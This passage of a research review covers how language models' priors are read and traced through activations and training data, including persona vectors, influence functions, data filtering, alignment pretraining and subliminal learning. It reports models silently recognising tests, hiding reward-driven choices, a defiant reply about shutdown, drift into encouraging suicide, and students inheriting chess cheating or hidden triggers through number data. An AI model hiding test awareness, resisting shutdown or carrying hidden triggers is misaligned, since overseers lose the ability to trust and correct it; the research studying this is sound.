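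The intervention also reduced the bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. A college suggests prestige and region as well as race, but the intervention used a race direction derived from unrelated data, so its success is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race. This is one of the clearest cases of an intervention revealing a social default that isn't visible in what a model writes. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, by under 0.5% for two models and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

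### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues turned the same kind of subtraction into a general method for character traits. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The researcher prompts the model to respond with the trait and without it, and computes

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Researchers can measure the trait in a new response by projecting the response's activations onto the vector. They can also shift the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering.

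In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to map the defaults of two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, across 53 traits. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added at most 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. When the models played a clinician, their defaults matched a psychologist's view of what was desirable on 16 of 17 traits. Steering had its largest effects on traits outside these defaults, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

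Most of the labels in this map can be reproduced without the vectors. gpt-oss-20b rated both models' unsteered answers, including its own, and those ratings alone reproduced 92.5% of the labels for Qwen3-8B and 88.5% for gpt-oss-20b. The defaults are therefore mostly visible in the text, and the vectors add information about how easily the model leaves them. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the shifts might come from any disturbance of that size to the activations.

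Failing to extract a vector for a trait doesn't show that the model lacks the trait. When gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of "evil" responses, there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a less restrained fine-tuned variant instead, and adding it to the original model raised that model's score for evil to as much as 62. A saved vector also needs a record of the weights and layer it came from. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

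Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured a more basic default, the character a model speaks as. A pretrained model can continue a text as many different characters, and fine-tuning makes a helpful assistant the usual speaker, which is in effect a prior over who is talking. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. The main line of variation ran from ghosts and bards to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. The pretrained version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, had nearly the same lines of variation, so they probably come from pretraining.

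A model can drift from its default during a conversation. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to it, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature led them to drift further from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this. A measurement taken at the start of a conversation may therefore not hold later, even though the weights are the same.

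Steering can also put a model into a state that ordinary use does not produce. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two ways of prompting for a persona gave similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, but activations under steering had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. A model's behavior under steering may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior when a user's words bring out the same trait.

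### Descriptions in words

A probe or persona vector answers only the question that its maker thought to ask. Another approach trains a language model to take in an activation and write a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, paired two such models. The first turns an activation h into text, and the second tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

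‖h − rebuilt h‖²

which is like the objective of a sparse autoencoder with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of features. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it assumed the user was a native Russian speaker, well before the reply began. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

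In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate analysis of features supported this, and found that the model drew more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. The model was right to rely on its own arithmetic, but a reader could not have known from the reply that it had rejected the tool's result.

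Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether models assumed they were being tested, which models often leave unspoken. They examined 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic usually lowered the rate.

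The researchers also tested whether editing a description of the model's internal activity would change its behaviour. A system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to reproduce through the public interface, so outside users would have trouble checking the result.

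The main problem is that the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read, such as naming a historical source that is not there. General themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check statements about the text by comparing them with it, but they can't do the same for statements about what the model believes. The descriptions may also be biased because the describing model was first trained on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text.

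Activation oracles, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. This makes it easier to check a specific assumption, but the question can suggest its own answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed the scores of oracles they had trained by as much as 10%. An oracle's stated confidence is not a safe guide either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that it does not reflect signs of uncertainty in the oracle's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that specialised training on the activations of a model with a secret word could give oracles blind spots for particular concepts.

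### From strengths to probabilities

Even an accurate reading of a feature doesn't give a prior, because it measures the feature's strength, and the strengths of a set of features don't have to sum to one or correspond to any odds. The rate of flagged transcripts isn't a prior either, since it depends on how many tokens are checked. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts and checking 500 would flag 39%, with no change in what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the model's degree of belief and use them only for comparisons.

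The best reply comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which connects directions to Bayes' rule. If a model represents a concept along one direction, adding m units of that direction should change the log-odds of the concept by a constant amount, whatever the input. A change in the prior would do exactly that. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, with diminishing returns, so

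log-odds of the concept = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is how quickly the evidence's value declines.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The concept's prior probability is 1.8%, and its probability reaches 50% after 16 examples, since √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the prior to 12% and reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% to four.

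The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, then asked whether it would make a given statement. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths the researchers had not used to fit it.

This gives steering a meaningful scale, but it does not let anyone read b from the activations. The researchers fitted all four constants to the model's answers, so they still inferred the prior from behaviour. A constant shift could also represent constant evidence rather than a prior, the same ambiguity that affected Cheng and colleagues' estimates. The formula covers only a choice between a concept and its absence. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, had no clear effect on some models, and stopped following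 the formula when it was too strong.

A prior over several possibilities is harder to read. *Stories in Space* (2026) used probes to follow a model's degree of belief in several concepts as it read a story. The probes' raw predictions were miscalibrated, and steering towards sadness also changed the model's belief in anger. If the concepts were mutually exclusive, raising the prior of one would, under Bayes' rule, leave the odds among the others unchanged. But sadness and anger can occur together, so some of the change in anger could reflect a reasonable belief about how they are related. The size of the change alone does not show how much of it does.

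## Tracing and changing priors through the training data

Reading a model's activations can reveal an assumption the model is using, but not where it came from. The model acquired it in training, and most training data is text, which people can search, edit and version. If developers could find and change the documents behind an unwanted assumption, they could correct the prior at its source, and the corpus would also be a written record of that prior. They would need to be able to tell which documents matter, and edits to those documents would have to affect the model as a reader would expect.

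### Influence functions

The obvious way to find out what a document contributed is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford a separate training run for each of several billion documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training document z and a query q, such as a question together with the model's answer,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

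L is the loss, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to a text.

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It lists how much that loss would change with a small change in each weight, and so describes how the document pulled on the weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights move. Its inverse converts a pull into a movement. In steep directions the rest of the training set holds the weights in place, while in flat directions a small pull moves them a long way.
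- ∇L(q) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the query.

The formula comes from working out how removing z would change the trained weights. At the end of training, the average gradient over all n documents is zero. Without z, it would be −∇L(z)/n, and the weights would have to shift by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n to bring it back to zero. This shift changes the loss on the query by the influence divided by n. If the influence is positive, removing the document would make the answer less probable.

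Suppose a model has only two weights, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A document with gradient (3, 0) has an influence of 3/10, or 0.3, while one with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1/0.5, or 2. The second document's gradient is a third as large, but its influence is almost seven times as large because little else in the training set constrains the second weight.

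For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that a document's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the reverse of their order in the query. A sentence that names a person and then her job may therefore have little influence on the model's answer to a question that gives the job and asks for the person.

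*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations in current use, all of which work with compressed gradients. GradSim leaves out H and measures only how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, so it would give both documents in the example the same score. TrackStar replaces H with a matrix that records how the gradients of different texts vary together. K-FAC stays closest to the true H, approximating it for each layer as a product of smaller matrices. Further compression makes larger models feasible. *LoRIF* (2026) keeps only a factorised form of each gradient and has been used on models with 70 billion parameters. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), this form takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

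The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method performed poorly in most tests. The researchers blamed errors in approximating H, uncertain convergence, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

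### How well attribution predicts removal

Researchers test attribution methods by retraining models. They train on many random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset to predict the loss on a query, and compare the predicted ranking of the subsets with their ranking by actual loss. The correlation between the two rankings is called the linear datamodeling score. Without randomness in training, a perfect method would score 1. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) averages out this randomness by retraining several times on each subset.

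Scores for pretraining are low. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets and 500 queries. Its own method, which learns small edits to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on each subset, scored highest at every model size, at 0.16 to 0.18. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank. LoGRA, which uses gradients, scored 0.11 to 0.13, little better than a general-purpose measure of textual similarity, which scored 0.10 to 0.13.

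Random subsets are a hard test because they contain similar mixtures of text and have similar effects. Removing single documents is an even harder test. To measure the effects of 50 documents on a small model, *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

Attribution works better when particular documents have strongly affected the model. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on web text to which they had added copies of maths problems from a benchmark. LoGRA's most extreme scores identified 62% of the copies, against about 1% by chance, and adding STRIDE raised this to 74%. An encoder trained to find related documents retrieved more, but its success rate was similar for problems the model had memorised (90%) and those it had not (94%). The encoder was detecting identical wording, which is not evidence that the model learned from the copies.

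These results make surprising attributions hard to interpret. When prompted with "When humans try to shut me down, I will", OLMo-2-7B wrote a defiant reply, which Dagli and colleagues traced to advice for federal contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown. The model may have picked up something from the shared word, but with scores this low, an auditor shouldn't accept that explanation without removing such documents and retraining.

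### Documents that support a belief indirectly

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the documents that influence functions rank highest contain what the model learned. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern or stated a given fact. They applied influence functions only where the first model had learned the pattern or fact and the second had not.

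Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations. Simple word matching always found sentences with reflexives.

Many of the other sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only Paris make Paris a more likely answer in general. So part of what looks like knowledge of a fact may be a prior over answers, learned from a huge number of sentences that never state the fact.

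The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well enough to test. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and for rarer names every sentence that mentioned either. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts it had known, about 40%. Some sentences that used other names probably remained, but the result suggests that deleting the documents that state a belief often won't delete the belief.

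### Matching the words

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for training documents that share wording with a model's answer, rather than documents that influenced it. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase takes only about 42 comparisons. Starting from each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the passages made of the rarest words, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Then it ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

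If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the training pages that contain those words and judge whether they are reliable. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. The model might have written the same sentence without being trained on them.

The tool can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and in longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

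Exact matching is little help in tracing most priors. A model's expectation about how long men live could come from millions of obituaries and biographies, none of which shares a phrase with its estimate. Exact matching also requires the complete corpus, which most developers keep private, so outsiders have to rely on legal disclosure or on tests of whether a model has seen a particular text.

### Removing text

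A developer can change a corpus without knowing what each document does, mainly by filtering documents out, changing how often the model sees them, or adding new ones. In Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, tripling the documents that express a concept would change its prior odds from 1:9 to 1:3. Real models may not follow this calculation, so a developer can only find out the actual effect by training one.

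In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The strongest version skipped this review and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

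The filtered models performed at about chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to put back. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering stops a model from learning the material, whereas later training can hide what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored nothing in the filtered models, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics.

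Filtering the training data changes a model's priors but doesn't stop it from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data used it to answer questions about its contents. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

They also tried adding documents with false information about the same topics, expecting this to make the models even less capable. The false documents had no clear benefit and often made the filtered models score higher on the test. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions, and that documents rewritten one by one did not give the models a coherent false belief.

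### Changing how the text portrays AI

A model also learns from its training data what AI systems are like. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) examines whether models trained on text about badly behaved AI behave badly as a result. It defines the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when it plays a particular character, here an AI assistant.

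They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories.

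The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question offered a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not like those in the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

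| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 9% figure alone would be weak evidence that the change generalises, because the model had been trained on an average of about 2,800 documents on situations resembling each question. The 6% on textbook questions is better evidence, though both sets of questions came from the same writer and deal with the same kinds of risk. The model may also have learned to recognise which of two answers sounds principled, and that would not necessarily affect what it does in a long task.

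Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The difference between the models persisted. Under a prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the safety examples in the post-training mainly concerned misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by AI, so more relevant examples might have narrowed the gap.

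Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them late chose the misaligned action two percentage points more often than the one trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore adjust this prior in an existing model without repeating most of its training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability dropped by two to four points, though some of that drop could be chance because each condition had only one training run.

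This is stronger evidence about causes than influence functions have produced, because the training texts differed in a known way and the researchers measured the result. They released the models, data and questions for others to check. However, each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, so an auditor could test only a few assumptions this way.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined similar methods in models with up to 110 billion parameters. In simple cases, when post-training examples fitted two possible motives equally well, training the model on documents beforehand could steer it towards one of them. But the models did not reliably learn rules that neither the documents nor the post-training examples demonstrated. The paper concludes that public evidence is not enough to show that the approach can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

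Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. As with the false biology documents, the effect was the opposite of what a reader of the corpus would expect.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

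Some documents that shape a model contain no sign at all of what they will teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
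2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers often named owls when asked for its favorite animal. They found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

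Their theory explains why a shared starting point helps. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is

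Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts at all, including lists of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. This does not guarantee that a particular trait will come along, but it shows how numbers can carry something unrelated to numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the same product can be negative.

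Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can occur without a shared start, the condition that Cloud and colleagues identified, but is far stronger with one. They used small models whose makers had published versions with different starting weights and orderings of the training text. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and in those cases the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the ordering differed, 19% of the students did so, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

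The strength of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small correction to the weights instead of adjusting them all. In their tests, transfer was strongest with corrections of intermediate size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found instead that the smallest corrections transfer most. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. They also found that penalizing large changes had a similar effect to LoRA, and that full fine-tuning transferred the preference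 too when they used far more data, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too dismissive.

Nief and colleagues also trained a Qwen model, using Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In the strongest case, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers to questions about favourite animals when that prompt was present, but in only 13% when it was missing. An auditor who tested the model without the prompt would have seen little sign of this preference.

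Traits more worrying than a fondness for animals can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess by adding a direction, much like a persona vector, to its activations. Its student attempted to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In the chess experiment and in one version of the French experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

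### Reading the corpus with the model

Part of the signal in the numbers can come from simple frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, so how fragile it is seems to vary between models.

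*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087", and that prompting the model with "087" could make it favour owls. This link exists only in the model, so someone who only counted the numbers in a corpus couldn't tell that a surplus of one number means "owl".

An auditor who has both the corpus and the model can do better. The teacher's lists should be slightly more probable under the prompt "You love owls" than without it. Suppose the difference in log-probability averages 0.01 per list. One list changes the odds that the teacher had the prompt by only 1%, but 10,000 lists add 100 to the log-odds, which is enough to make the auditor nearly certain. However, the auditor still has to think of testing a prompt about owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions work by Hu and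 colleagues that recovers a teacher's trait from its data by automatically searching over prompts. This is a promising way to audit data that one model generated, although the search has to find the right prompt among a vast number of others.

The same comparison can create a bias as well as detect one. In logit-linear selection, a method Feng and colleagues also study, a model scores pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing dataset by how much a biased system prompt would favour the preferred answer. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias, even though no new text has been generated.

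### Models built on other models

Developers now use models to write training text, filter web pages, rewrite documents and judge answers. These models often come from other organisations, and nobody keeps a complete record of which ones were used. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) reconstructed these dependencies for Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, four releases with unusually good documentation.

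The ModSleuth system uses an AI agent to collect official papers, model and dataset descriptions, and code. The agent works out which names refer to the same model or dataset, records each dependency with the passage that supports it, and repeats the process for every model and dataset it finds. Another language model checks the evidence. ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies across the four releases, more than three times as many as the best general-purpose system found. Separate searches further upstream brought the total to 1,654, in chains of up to eight steps. Between 75 and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release.

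Developers used a model or other resource to generate, filter or otherwise process training data in 350 of the 1,654 links. A model inherited another's weights in only 28. These figures don't show what share of the training text other models wrote, because a single link could represent a handful of examples or billions of words.

Some of the links were hard to find. The main paper on DR Tulu attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from another system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier that was itself trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B. Llama's ratings of educational value therefore helped shape SmolLM3's training text, although SmolLM3's documentation doesn't mention Llama. In several cases, even the developers had not known about a dependency.

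An auditor worried about subliminal learning can use such a map to find the models to check first, which are those that inherit another model's weights and also train on its outputs, because transfer is strongest when the two models share a starting point. A corpus version also needs to record which model wrote or selected each part, since this may not be clear from the text alone. ModSleuth can recover only what developers have disclosed, so it would miss a private model that a developer used to filter data and never mentioned. Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound.

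## Moving facts out of the weights into an editable database

Editing a training corpus changes a model only after someone retrains it, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that even then the model may keep many of the deleted facts. Limited memory language models instead learn during pretraining to look up specific facts in a database rather than memorise them, so a developer can later change a fact by editing a line of text.

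### Why attaching a database is not enough

The main forerunner is the nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It stores the contexts that occurred in its training text, each with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and mixes their answers with its own:

p(next token) = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

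Suppose a town has a new mayor, but the weights still assign the old mayor's name a probability of 60%. If λ is 0.25 and the operator deletes every stored context that contains the old name, the mixture still assigns that name a probability of 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, because the weights also store the fact and editing the database doesn't change them.

The same is true of retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way of connecting a model to documents. A search engine finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, but the model keeps everything it memorised in training and may use that instead.

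Nearest-neighbour models also search the database for every token, whether or not it is part of a fact. Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to look up only specific knowledge. They give the example that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. The date, place and names are specific to him, so they belong in the database. Everyone is born to a mother at some time and place, so that general knowledge can stay in the weights.

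### One sentence, token by token

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the published version of that work, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) store each fact as a triplet of entity, relation and value. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of documents, and a smaller model trained on this sample marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million triplets and a copy of the corpus with a lookup inserted before each fact.

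The table shows what happens to "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769".

| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss? | Source when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | The model writes it |
| A marker that opens the lookup | Yes | The model writes it |
| The query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and their markers | Yes | The model writes it |
| The returned value: "August 15, 1769" | No | The database supplies it |
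| A marker that closes the lookup | No | The software inserts it |
| "August 15, 1769" in the sentence itself | Yes | The model copies it |

The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction with some tokens left out:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. The date does count towards the loss when it appears in the sentence, but by then it is also in the context, a few tokens back. The model can predict it by copying, so training puts little pressure on the weights to store it.

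Zhao and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on facts about invented authors. With ordinary training, the loss on the returned values fell quickly, a sign of memorisation. When they excluded those values from the training objective, the loss on them stayed high.

### Querying by hidden state

Many facts don't fit into the relational format's triplets, and a lookup can fail because the model words its query differently from the database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removed both limitations. A stored value can be any short piece of text, and the model's activations replace the written query. When the model produces a marker that announces a fact, the software takes the last layer's activations at that position, finds the most similar vector in the database, and inserts the text stored with it.

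The model has to learn activations that work as queries. For this, each fact in the training text comes with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and the same model reads the question too. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + 0.25 · matching loss

The prediction loss again leaves out the retrieved text. For fact i, with activation f and question vectors q, the matching loss is

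−log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the batch. Feldman and colleagues average this with the same expression in the other direction, from questions to facts. The loss is low when a fact's activation is much closer to its own question than to the others. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes small differences matter: if a fact has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.5 to another, the odds in favour of the right one are about 73 to 1.

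After training, the model processes the corpus once more. The software saves the activation at each fact marker as a key, with the original words as the value and a link to the source document. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for a relational version that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt as a baseline. Adding 90 billion tokens of web text brought the total to about 2.2 billion.

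### Prediction and factual accuracy

Feldman and colleagues trained Co-LMLM models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and standard models of the same sizes on the same text. They measured perplexity, where a score of 10 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 11.8 at the smaller size, compared with 14.4 for the standard model, and 10.5 at the larger size, compared with 14.0. These figures are somewhat generous to Co-LMLM, because the test fixes where lookups occur and doesn't penalise the model for failing to start one. The models ranked the same when the calculation included this penalty.

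The next table gives scores in percent for the 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia.

| Test | Standard model | Relational version | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult questions) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
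| FactScore (claims in biographies) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The last column is the best evidence that these facts are mostly in the database. On the three question-answering tests, disabling lookups lowered Co-LMLM's scores to about the standard model's level or below. On general language tests, the two kinds of model performed similarly.

With web text added, Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models answered from memory, so the comparison mainly shows how useful a database is for obscure facts.

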